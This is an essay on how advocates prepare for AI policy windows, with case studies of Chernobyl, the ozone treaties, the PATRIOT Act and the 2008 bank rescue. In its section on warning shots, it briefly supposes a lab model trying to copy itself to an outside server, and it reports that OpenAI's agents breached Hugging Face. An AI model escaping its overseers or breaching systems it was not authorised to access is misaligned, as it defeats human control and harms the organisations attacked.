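# Preparing for AI policy windows: forecasting trigger events, drafting bills and building contacts in advance

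## What a policy window is and how people prepare for one

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass that could not pass before. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 is a well-known example. People inside government already had proposals to widen its surveillance powers, but the proposals lacked the political support to become law. The September 11 attacks changed what Congress was willing to pass, and within weeks these proposals formed the core of the act, according to *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the first post in gabsherm's Substack series on AI policy after a crisis.

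Many people who work on AI policy expect policy windows to open. An AI system might cause a serious accident or help someone carry out a large cyberattack. A war or a power failure might also push AI up the agenda, even if no AI system caused it. Preparing means working out which shocks are likely to matter and having legal text and contacts ready before one happens. This work could matter more for AI than for most causes, gabsherm argues, because a coalition that loses a fight over an ordinary risk can try again some years later, when the risk is about the same size. If AI systems go from limited to dangerous within a few years, there may be only a handful of chances. That argument depends on a forecast about the speed of AI progress, and the series presents the value of preparation as a hypothesis still to be tested.

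### Kingdon's three streams

The idea of the policy window comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examined how the US federal government takes up some issues and ignores others. Political scientists call his account the multiple streams framework. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics each develop more or less independently, in any order, and that major change needs all three at once. He rejected the idea that policymaking follows a fixed sequence in which a policymaker spots a problem, officials work out the possible solutions and the policymaker picks the best one.

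The problem stream consists of the conditions that people want government to do something about. Policymakers can attend to only a few of these, and the seriousness of a problem does not determine which. In *During Disaster*, a study of how well COVID-19 fitted the theory, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) write that policymakers' attention follows indicators (statistics such as accident rates), feedback from existing programmes, and sudden events. Even a major event may not hold attention for long unless it confirms a worry that was, in Kingdon's words, "already in the back of people's minds".

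Proposals develop slowly in the policy stream. Researchers, congressional staff, civil servants and interest groups pass ideas around for years, and the ideas change along the way. Kingdon called this "softening", and advocates do it by circulating papers, testifying at hearings, pushing draft bills and taking people to lunch. The proposals that survive tend to look technically workable, fit the values of specialists in the field, cost a tolerable amount, and have a reasonable chance of being accepted by the public and elected officials.

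The politics stream covers the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. Even when a problem is prominent and a proposal is ready, the people in charge may still be opposed. Kingdon thought that in many cases only a change of government, or of the balance of power in Congress, would overcome that opposition.

Someone has to connect the three streams, and Kingdon calls the person or group that does this a policy entrepreneur. Policy entrepreneurs invest time and reputation in getting a proposal through when a window opens. They usually have the solution first and then look for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon wrote that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows how an event can join the streams. DeLeo and colleagues note that the spill broke a long deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law,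 which led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

Kingdon held that windows are brief because attention is brief. He compared them to the launch window of a space flight. A passage that Hudson reproduces in *Policy Windows* explains that a mission that misses its launch window has to wait for the next alignment. A summary of Kingdon's book on Commons Library, a site for campaigners, lists several ways in which a policy window shuts: people may believe that somebody has fixed the problem or conclude that no action is coming, the crisis may pass, a key official may leave, or no single alternative may emerge. People preparing for a window have little control over most of these, but they can do something about the last by arriving with one text that several groups already support. A ready proposal may also help to keep the window open because, on Kingdon's account, policymakers may stay with a problem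 only when they know that a solution exists.

Some policy windows open on a known date. A new administration or parliament can open one without any disaster, and people can plan for the election in advance.

The framework is hard to plan with because it is easier to see the streams meeting in hindsight than to predict it. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 serious applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, but they find that few stay faithful to Kingdon's original concepts, and they question whether anyone can isolate the causal effect of each element. Kingdon's work describes what has to be in place, but not how likely a particular shock is to lead to a law. Estimating that requires counting shocks and the laws that follow them.

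### Focusing events, warning shots and slow trends

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Birkland considers this too broad. He needed something he could measure for *After Disaster* (1997), which compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm affects, or could affect, a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time, so officials have little time to settle on an explanation before they face questions. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

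People who work on AI safety more often speak of a warning shot, an AI incident that shows the danger of worse ones without being a catastrophe itself. A warning shot need not harm anyone. If a model being tested in a laboratory tried to copy itself to an outside server and engineers stopped it at once, that would be a warning shot. Whether it was also a focusing event would depend on who heard about it. A result reported only in a technical appendix that no legislator reads would not be one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach fits both terms because it was sudden and public and did real but limited harm.

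Slow trends reach government through indicators such as employment figures. If AI displaces workers over several years, no single event will force everyone to pay attention. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that even COVID-19 did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It dominated the news and the business of Congress, but experts had expected a pandemic, and the harm built up over a long period across the whole world. They do not draw a sharp line between indicators and focusing events, though. In the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, cases rose so quickly that the figures had much the same effect as a disaster. By the same reasoning, if one large employer announced that it was replacing thousands of staff with AI, that might draw attention that years of labour statistics had not.

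The broadest term is trigger event, which means any event, whether or not AI caused it, that a preparer expects could open a policy window. Wars, spying cases and blackouts can all qualify. This breadth is useful because officials' interest in AI has not always centered on accidents. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examined 63 strategic documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 that the US federal government had selected. The great majority of the events and statistics they cited concerned economic benefits and geopolitical rivalry, and very few concerned social or ethical harm. Federal officials' concerns have changed since, but a planner in 2020 who listed only AI accidents would have missed much of what officials were paying attention to.

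### The five steps

Preparing for a window takes five steps: collecting possible trigger events, ranking them, drafting the text, building the contacts and planning the first days.

People preparing for a policy window first list the events that could open one, because different shocks call for different laws. A cyberattack by an AI system might create support for a duty to report incidents, while a war might create support for controls on chips. No organisation can draft bills for every event, so preparers rank events by how likely they are, how far they would move legislators, and whether there is a measure worth passing that would fail without the shock. A likely and alarming event can still rank low if nobody has a good law to propose after it.

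A prepared bill is legislative text written before the event it is meant to address and kept ready to introduce or amend. gabsherm recommends proposals that are short enough to serve as the starting point for a negotiation and technically sound enough to withstand scrutiny, and advises circulating them early so that the staff who will write the law have already seen them when they need them. Schiff's study suggests why a statement of principle is a poor substitute. The federal documents it examined contained many broad remarks about the ethics of AI, but these often failed to become specific policy, possibly because nobody had a technically feasible or politically acceptable measure to go with them.

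Building contacts takes longer than drafting a bill. Members of Congress tend to take their cues from people they already trust, often their own staff, before they turn to outside experts. An expert who first writes to a committee in the week of a crisis competes with everyone else doing the same. The plan for the first days settles who will explain the event in public, who will call which office, which version of the text will go out, and which bad proposals will need an answer. It also has to allow for uncertainty about who or what caused the event, including whether an AI system did, because investigators may need longer to establish the cause than legislators will wait.

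### Who prepares

People inside government have an advantage that outsiders cannot easily match. In the three American cases that gabsherm reviews (the PATRIOT Act, the 2008 bank rescue and a 2022 cyber reporting law), the legislation grew out of relationships inside government. The cases are therefore better evidence that preparation works for insiders than that it works for outside advocates.

Think tanks and advocacy groups such as RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Future of Life Institute produce testimony, analysis and draft frameworks for AI law. In gabsherm's judgement, the proposals exist but lack the positioning that would get them heard. Some bodies that might have brought outside expertise into government also no longer exist. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that examined major hacks, ended in the middle of an investigation.

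Industry is better placed. The same post reports more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending. Those figures measure general capacity, not spending on crisis planning, but a company that already has a lobbyist has built some of the contacts it would need, even if it hired the lobbyist for another purpose.

Groups prepare for different outcomes. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after an event some groups try to expand the issue and others try to contain it. After an AI incident, a safety organisation will probably describe a danger common to all advanced systems, and the developer a fault in one product. Sceptics of crisis lawmaking can cite DeLeo and colleagues, who observe that many laws passed after disasters do little more than send extra money to existing programmes without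 examining whether those programmes work. A law that passes quickly may therefore change little.

### How a bill moves

In the US Congress only a member can introduce a bill, so an outside group needs a sponsor. The bill goes to the committee responsible for its subject, and the committee's chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills never leave committee. Those that do need floor time, which the leaders of each chamber control, and in the Senate most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it.

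That route is slow for a window that may last weeks, so drafters look for a bill that is already moving towards passage, such as the annual defence bill, and try to attach their text to it. Such a bill is called a legislative vehicle. Cairney and Zahariadis describe how, when a major bill looks likely to pass, many participants arrive, each hoping to add a favoured solution. A careful preparer may keep two versions of a proposal, one that stands alone and a shorter one that fits as an amendment. State legislatures are another route, though Congress may later displace their laws with a federal one (preemption).

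In the European Union, with few exceptions, only the European Commission, the Union's executive, can propose laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on a common text. A friendly member of the Parliament can press the Commission to act but, unlike an American senator, cannot normally introduce a bill. Cairney and Zahariadis think Kingdon's framework is well suited to the Union, where power is spread over several institutions and the process is often unpredictable.

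The policy window model seems to fit the United Kingdom less well, because one party can dominate Parliament. A government with a secure majority controls most of the House of Commons timetable and can take an emergency bill through all its stages in days. Backbenchers' bills seldom become law without government support, so someone preparing for a policy window in the UK usually gains more from contact with the minister and the officials who draft the department's bills than with a sympathetic backbencher.

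## Chernobyl and the ozone hole: international agreements after a shock

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a shock has to prompt many governments, including rivals, to act at about the same time. People who hope for an international agreement on AI after a serious incident often cite as precedents the nuclear conventions that followed the 1986 Chernobyl accident and the 1987 protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In both cases, officials had been working on the problem for years before the shock.

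### Two nuclear conventions in five months

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. Radioactive material drifted across much of Europe, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. No worldwide treaty required it to warn anyone. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civilian nuclear power, adopted two treaties to fill this gap.

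The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happened must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected. It must then supply what it knows about the time, place and cause, the quantity released, the weather and the protective measures it plans. The second treaty, on assistance, sets rules for requesting and sending help. Each member tells the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment it could lend. A state that receives a request must answer promptly but may refuse.

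Governments had been considering these ideas since the late 1950s. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a 1987 review in the IAEA's bulletin, the agency had a plan from 1959 for helping members after radiation accidents, and four Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with it in 1963. A wider agreement could not be reached, so in 1967 the IAEA circulated model texts that neighbouring states could adapt. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a binding convention. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) recounts that governments saw the benefits but expected long negotiations. They settled for advisory guidelines that might later serve as the basis for a treaty. The IAEA issued one set on assistance in 1984 and another on reporting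 accidents in 1985.

On 21 May 1986, less than four weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's governing board called for two conventions. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August under a Dutch chairman, Ambassador van Gorkom. They started with working drafts of both agreements, which are included in the IAEA's published record of the negotiations.

The negotiators' hardest argument was over nuclear weapons. Most of the experts who spoke at the last meeting wanted states to report every accident that spread radiation, including accidents with warheads and weapons tests. The American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, and these changed only the day before the talks ended. According to the minutes in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the chairman settled the dispute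 by adding a short article under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not otherwise cover. The Soviet Union, the United States, China and Britain all accepted it because it left the decision to them.

The experts left other disputes unresolved. Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted the duty to report to begin as soon as a government took emergency measures to protect its own people, even if no radiation had yet crossed a border, but they did not get this. The Swiss expert also warned that countries would interpret the reporting threshold, "radiological safety significance", in very different ways. European governments had already disagreed after Chernobyl about how to apply the same international radiation limits.

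Each convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect 30 days after the third consented. The notification convention was in force by 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention by February 1987. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency now lists 136 parties to the notification convention, including a few international organisations.

### Why the Soviet Union took part

The Soviet Union, which had the most to be embarrassed about, was among the first governments to call for the notification treaty. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, said nothing in public about the accident for more than two weeks. In a television address on 14 May, he proposed an international early-warning system, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gorbachev Urges A-Plant Warnings* (1986). Time magazine saw the speech as an effort to limit the damage and strike back at critics. He then wrote to Margaret Thatcher,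 the British prime minister, presenting Chernobyl as one of many accidents and reporting as a duty for every country. In the letter, Gorbachev (1986) argued that safe nuclear power should become an obligation on all states and counted 152 accidents worldwide in which power stations had leaked radioactivity.

The White House answered the speech the same day. Its statement, now in the Reagan Library, complained of unfounded charges against the United States but strongly supported prompt reporting of accidents. Both superpowers had therefore backed the main idea a week before the IAEA's board met. The Soviet Union was already a member of the agency, which avoided an argument over who should host the talks.

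The treaties also required little of the Soviet Union, which would have to report future accidents but would not have to close any reactors or admit inspectors. The lawyer Berthold Moser noted in a 1989 article, later reprinted by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, that 17 or 18 reactors of the dangerous Chernobyl design were still running in the Soviet Union.

Rules on the safety of the plants themselves took much longer. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, and they accepted it only in a form that mixes binding duties with softer incentives. Reform of the treaties on compensation for nuclear damage lasted from 1988 to 2004. Governments agreed quickly where a text already existed and compliance required little of them.

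### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light would break them apart there and free chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that helps protect people from skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the science and delayed broader regulation for about ten years.

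In May 1985, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station in Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. It had fallen far more than anyone had forecast, and satellite maps of the "hole" soon made the loss easy to show on television.

By then the UN Environment Programme had been running negotiations for several years. In March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared, governments had signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to research and to sharing information but set no limits on CFCs, because the negotiators had failed to agree on any. The United States, Canada and several European countries outside the European Community wanted to ban most uses of CFCs in spray cans, while the Community preferred a cap on production capacity. The governments agreed to keep negotiating and aim for a protocol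 by 1987, so a timetable and two rival sets of draft terms existed before the public had heard of the hole.

Substitutes were less ready than some later accounts suggest. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had looked for alternatives in the 1970s and then cut back the work. In 1986 it said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation made them worth producing, and it backed an international limit. This weakened the main opposition in Washington, where Secretary of State George Shultz was already pressing a sceptical administration to support a strong treaty. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed the UN programme, brokered the remaining compromises.

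Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and it required regular scientific reviews so that governments could tighten the limits later. They did so repeatedly, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every UN member state has since joined, and the world has phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

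It is hard to say how much the hole contributed to this. When governments adopted the protocol, scientists had not yet established that CFCs were causing the hole. The strongest evidence, from research flights over Antarctica, came out about two weeks later. The negotiators based their limits on older forecasts of gradual ozone loss, and they might have reached some agreement without the hole. Alarm about the hole probably made the limits stricter.

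### The Kigali Amendment: a text that waited seven years

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed amending the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs, and the United States, Canada and Mexico put forward a similar text. Although the treaty and draft wording were already in place, the parties did not adopt an amendment until October 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda.

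India, China and several Gulf states had objected for years to limits on hydrofluorocarbons. They worried about the cost of new coolants, and some argued that greenhouse gases belonged in the climate treaties. They changed their minds without a sudden disaster. China shifted after Presidents Obama and Xi reached an understanding in 2013, substitutes improved, and the negotiators rewrote the timetable to suit the holdouts. Rich countries agreed to begin cutting in 2019. Most developing countries had until 2024 to freeze their use, and India and some of the hottest countries had until 2028.

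The amendment shows anyone writing a treaty in advance that governments can reach a binding agreement without a shock, but also that a draft can wait seven years because the states whose support it most depends on do not want it. The dates, which mattered most to the amendment's opponents, also changed between the first drafts and the version that passed.

### Three shocks that produced little binding law

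The Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979, seven years before Chernobyl. About 140,000 people left the area, and the United States rewrote its rules on operator training and emergency planning. Very little radiation escaped and none of it did harm abroad, so other governments treated the accident as an American failure that they could learn from. It led to no treaty, but it did produce voluntary international safety reviews, a system for reporting incidents and the two sets of IAEA guidelines. Without it, governments might have had less prepared material to draw on in 1986. American power companies also responded by setting up an institute to inspect one another's plants, which became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators after Chernobyl.

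The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. The IAEA's members responded with a non-binding action plan. They also strengthened peer review and the practical arrangements under existing conventions, according to the IAEA. Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have set tougher design standards for reactors, but the United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the parties issued a non-binding declaration instead. The accident did help bring a 1997 compensation treaty into force. The treaty had been waiting for enough nuclear states to join, and it took effect in 2015 after Japan did so.

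The size of a shock is a poor guide to the law that follows. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led within two years to a revision of the International Health Regulations, which are binding. COVID-19 was far larger, killing at least seven million people and reaching every major power, yet the main new treaty took more than five years. Governments quarrelled over where the virus came from and competed for vaccine supplies. In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization agreed to negotiate a treaty, and in May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, without the United States. They left the rules for sharing pathogen samples, and the vaccines developed from them, to a later annex.

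### Two lists of conditions

Two recent attempts to explain such differences were written with AI in mind. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, examined the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. They conclude that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because four conditions held together:

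- The harm was symmetric, meaning that it hit all the major economies.
- Institutions able to respond already existed.
- Experts understood the cause and agreed on it.
- A few bodies had the authority to act quickly.

Governments also need interests that stay aligned long enough for a reform to last, on their account.

Another review for people who work on AI governance compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19. It names five conditions for an international agreement: clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, an existing institution, aligned political interests and a solution that is ready to use. The table applies these conditions to the shocks in this section, though several entries are judgement calls.

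| Shock | Cause clear at the time? | Harm across borders? | Institution in place? | Interests aligned? | Text or solution ready? | New binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | None |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Montreal Protocol, after 28 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on reporting and aid | Yes | Two conventions, after 5 months |
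| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Slight | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| COVID-19, 2020 | No | Yes | Yes, but weak | No | No | Pandemic Agreement, after 5 years |

The lists overlap on institutions, a clear cause and interests, but differ on how widely the harm must spread. Wilkinson and colleagues think the most promising events hurt all the major powers equally, so that nobody can shift the blame or gain an advantage. Chernobyl meets the looser condition that harm crosses borders, but not this stricter one, because the fallout landed mainly on the Soviet Union and Europe and did little harm in the United States. The difference matters for AI because an accident that badly damaged one superpower and spared the other would meet the looser condition but might make cooperation less likely.

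Only the list of five includes a ready solution as a separate condition. Chatham House puts more weight on who has the authority to act and whether people trust the experts, but it also recommends preparing treaty frameworks in advance. Authority explains the bank rescues of 2008 better than it explains the agreements after Chernobyl, because the IAEA could not give orders to governments. It did have a meeting place, staff who could draft, and guidelines that its members had already approved.

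The two also define success differently. The Chatham House paper includes the Basel III capital rules for banks and Britain's reorganisation of its cyber defences after WannaCry. Neither is a treaty, so both would count as failures if success required a binding international agreement. The paper mentions Chernobyl only briefly, and says that Cold War tensions had previously blocked the nuclear conventions. According to the legal history, governments in the early 1980s also expected a treaty to take too long, so they chose guidelines instead.

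By either list, the prospects for an AI agreement are discouraging. Investigators may struggle to show whether a model, its developer or a malicious user caused an event, and no AI body has the IAEA's mix of technical staff and diplomatic standing. National interests are also further apart. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outside inspectors examining confidential model weights. A duty to report serious incidents would probably meet less resistance than a limit on training, as it did in 1986, because it would require each side to give up less.

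The evidence for any of this is thin. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only five cases. Having an institution cannot explain why only some shocks led to treaties, because every case had one. Three Mile Island and Fukushima had a clear cause but produced no new treaty, while the ozone hole lacked a clear cause and did produce one. Harm across borders is the only condition that matches all five outcomes, but only if Fukushima's slight effects abroad are counted as no harm, and with so few cases, one of the five conditions could fit by chance. Aligned interests match every case except COVID-19, where governments reached an agreement despite their quarrels. That condition also comes close to restating the result, since observers often infer that interests were aligned because governments signed. It is useful for planning only when someone can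 check it beforehand, as they could in 1986, when DuPont changed its position a year before the Montreal meeting.

The choice of cases adds to the problem. The review behind the list of five used shocks that were well documented and often mentioned in discussions of AI, and Chatham House chose three that contrasted with one another. Neither sample was random, and both studies judged which conditions had been met after the outcomes were known. This kind of selection is most likely to leave out accidents that briefly alarmed several governments and then led to nothing.

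## The USA PATRIOT Act and the 2008 bank rescue: emergency laws built from existing plans

A national legislature can respond to a shock faster than treaty negotiators can. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the bank rescue of 2008 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Officials drew on earlier plans both times. The Justice Department had surveillance proposals that Congress had already considered as legislation, while the Treasury had a memo listing its options but no draft bill.

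### Surveillance powers that Congress had left aside

In History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), a law professor recalled that many observers in 2001 saw the bill as a collection of extreme proposals that had long been rejected. This is an opponent's description, but the history of three surveillance provisions supports a milder version.

In 1995, after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, the Clinton administration asked Congress to loosen the rules for roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone instead of covering a particular one. Congress had allowed them in criminal cases since 1986, but only if investigators showed that the suspect was changing phones to avoid surveillance. The administration wanted to drop that requirement. Congress left the change out of its 1996 anti-terrorism act, and Republican leaders refused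 it again that summer after a bomb exploded at the Atlanta Olympics. In 1998, Congress relaxed the rule in an intelligence bill that drew little attention. Section 206 of the PATRIOT Act then extended roving wiretaps to foreign intelligence cases, in which a secret court approves the orders.

Police had also long been able to record the numbers a telephone dialled, without listening to the calls, if they certified to a court that the information was relevant to an investigation. After hackers disabled several large websites in February 2000, Senators Jon Kyl and Charles Schumer proposed extending this power to internet traffic and letting a single court order apply nationwide. The Clinton administration sent Congress a similar plan. The House Judiciary Committee preferred a bill that required police to give a judge specific facts. Congress passed none of these proposals. Section 216 of the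 PATRIOT Act later included the internet coverage and nationwide orders, but not the requirement to give a judge specific facts.

The third provision allows investigators to search a home and tell the owner later. Some courts already permitted this, and a 1999 Senate bill against methamphetamine would have written it into federal law. Members of both parties objected, and the version Congress enacted in 2000 left it out. Congress later adopted it as section 213 of the PATRIOT Act.

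The sponsors of these proposals were originally responding to an American bomber, website hackers and drug laboratories, not to al-Qaeda. This fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs.

### From the attacks to the signature

On 13 September, two days after the attacks, the Senate added the internet provision to a spending bill after very little debate. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, soon asked Congress to pass a much larger bill within a week. The Justice Department circulated its draft on 19 September. Viet Dinh, who ran the department's Office of Legal Policy, had led the team that assembled it. Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, had his staff write a rival draft, and the two sides spent about two weeks negotiating a common text.

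The House Judiciary Committee, whose members included some of the most conservative and most liberal people in Congress, wrote its own version. It cut back several of the department's requests and set the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2003. The committee approved this bill 36 to 0 on 3 October.

On 11 October the Senate voted 96 to 1 for the text its leaders had negotiated with the administration. The next day, House leaders replaced their committee's bill with one much closer to the Senate's. Most House Democrats received a copy only shortly before the vote, according to the History News Network article. The House passed the bill by 337 to 79, and negotiators settled the remaining differences informally. The House approved the final text by 357 to 66 on 24 October, the Senate followed by 98 to 1 on 25 October, and Bush signed it the next day. *The Making of the USA PATRIOT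 Act I*, a study of the process, found that legal writers commonly describe the act as rushed through Congress without the usual procedure.

The Justice Department therefore wrote the first draft, and a small group of congressional leaders and White House officials wrote the later ones. The department had asked for the power to hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, but Congress required the government to charge them or begin deporting them within seven days. The department also wanted its new powers to be permanent, but Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, insisted on an expiry date. The negotiators agreed that 16 surveillance provisions would lapse at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. These included roving wiretaps but not the internet provision or the delayed-notice searches.

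### "Break the Glass" and the three-page bill

The Treasury's planning for a bank rescue began in February 2008, when Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary, asked his staff to work through the options with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, describe this from the inside, since all three worked for the department. The task became urgent in March, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, two Treasury officials, wrote a memo with the title "Break the Glass", after the glass over a fire alarm. It went through more than a dozen versions in March and April, as Swagel (2009) later recounted, and set out four options:

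- buying mortgage-related assets that banks could not sell
- insuring those assets
- buying stakes in the banks themselves
- refinancing risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee

The plan was for a $500 billion fund, about twice one estimate of what American financial institutions would lose on mortgage securities. Kashkari described the memo in Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018) as ten pages with "No details just concepts". Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought it reasonable but shelved it because they were sure Congress would refuse. Jester and colleagues also recall a concern that a failed request could set off the collapse it was meant to prevent.

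Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. On 17 September Paulson told his staff that any rescue had to be simple, overwhelming in size and explicitly approved by Congress. Officials sketched a plan on a conference call the next morning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suddenly, those bailout buckets looked too small*. That night Paulson and Bernanke met congressional leaders. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. proposes sweeping bailout* reported that they agreed to develop a plan quickly but announced no details. On Saturday 20 September, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill asking for $700 billion.

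The ideas in the Treasury's bill were about five months old, but the bill itself almost certainly dates from the few days before the Treasury sent it. The officials involved describe the spring memo as a list of options, and none of them mentions a bill before September. The amounts in the memo and the bill also differ. Kashkari told Marketplace that the size of the September request rested on Paulson's judgement of how much Congress could be persuaded to give, which he could not have judged in April. The officials' accounts do not support later ones that merge the memo and the bill, such as gabsherm's claim that the Treasury had drafted the three-page proposal months before the crisis hit. Jester and colleagues date the proposal to 18 September, but Swagel's date of 20 September fits better with the newspaper's report that the leaders were still agreeing to draw up a plan on the evening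 of the 18th.

The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank critical of the rescue, wrote in October 2008 that Paulson had clearly not spent much time on his first proposal. It also said he should have put money directly into banks from the start (CEPR 2008).

### What Congress changed and how the Treasury used the money

The three-page bill would have let the treasury secretary buy mortgage-related assets on whatever terms he chose. Section 8 barred courts and agencies from reviewing his decisions, which caused an uproar. Swagel says the department meant the proposal as a starting point but concedes that sending something so sparse was a communication mistake.

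Many House Republicans opposed the plan. At a White House meeting on 25 September, their leader, John Boehner, warned that it lacked support in his party, according to CBS News' *Wild Day, No Deal*. Party leaders reached a deal two days later, but on 29 September the House rejected it by 228 votes to 205. Kashkari told Marketplace that constituents calling members had opposed the rescue by 99 to 1. The Dow Jones fell 777 points that afternoon, and the calls became evenly divided.

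The Senate then put the rescue into a House bill on insurance for mental illness and passed it 74 to 25. The House approved it 263 to 171 on 3 October. The text had grown from three pages to 110 in the version the House rejected, and then to 451, with about $150 billion of unrelated provisions, including tax, energy and disaster measures (Bloomberg Law Reports, 2020).

The final law, the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). It kept the $700 billion but released the money in stages. In place of section 8, Congress set up a special inspector general and a congressional oversight panel, and gave the government's auditors a role. It also added limits on executive pay, which the Treasury's proposal had lacked, according to the legal publisher CCH. Congressional staff insisted that the government receive rights to buy shares in the firms it helped.

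The three-page proposal let the Treasury buy only mortgage-related assets, but the act also let it buy any other financial instrument if the secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman, considered the purchase necessary for financial stability. *TARP Implementation*, an analysis prepared while Congress was considering changes to the programme, treats this addition as crucial because it determined what the Treasury could buy.

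The Treasury soon used the 2008 rescue act to buy stakes in banks, although officials had argued in public for buying mortgage assets. There were more than 20,000 kinds of mortgage security to price, and advisers expected even small test auctions to take until December. Buying stakes in banks was quicker, and each dollar invested could support 8 to 12 dollars of lending. On 14 October, 11 days after the act passed, the department announced that it would put up to $250 billion into banks. The banks would pay the government a 5 per cent dividend, rising to 9 per cent after five years to encourage them to repay the money. On 12 November Paulson confirmed that he had abandoned the asset purchases (MPR News, *About that bailout*, 2008). The Treasury also used the programme to rescue car manufacturers.

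The government invested roughly $245 billion in more than 700 banks, according to *Break the Glass* (McCormick, 2023). It earned a profit on those investments, although it lost money on the car companies and spent more on help for homeowners. In its assessment, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers the bank investments better than the original plan but points out that Paulson had told Congress it was approving something else. Kashkari drew a different lesson in *What the 2008 rescue package can teach us about today's relief bill* (2020), advising officials never to hesitate to change tactics in a crisis.

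### What the earlier plans achieved

Because of the "Break the Glass" memo, officials did not have to invent their options during the worst week of the crisis. Swagel writes that they knew the choices they faced in September from the spring. The memo's alternatives turned out to be more useful than its first choice. When that choice proved too slow, the Treasury already had a replacement that people in the department and the Federal Reserve had discussed.

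The Treasury also set the starting point of the negotiation. The final act was 150 times as long as the Treasury's proposal, but it kept the $700 billion and the broad authority to buy assets. The Justice Department had a similar advantage in 2001. A House committee agreed unanimously on a more cautious bill, but that bill lost to the text the administration had worked out with the Senate.

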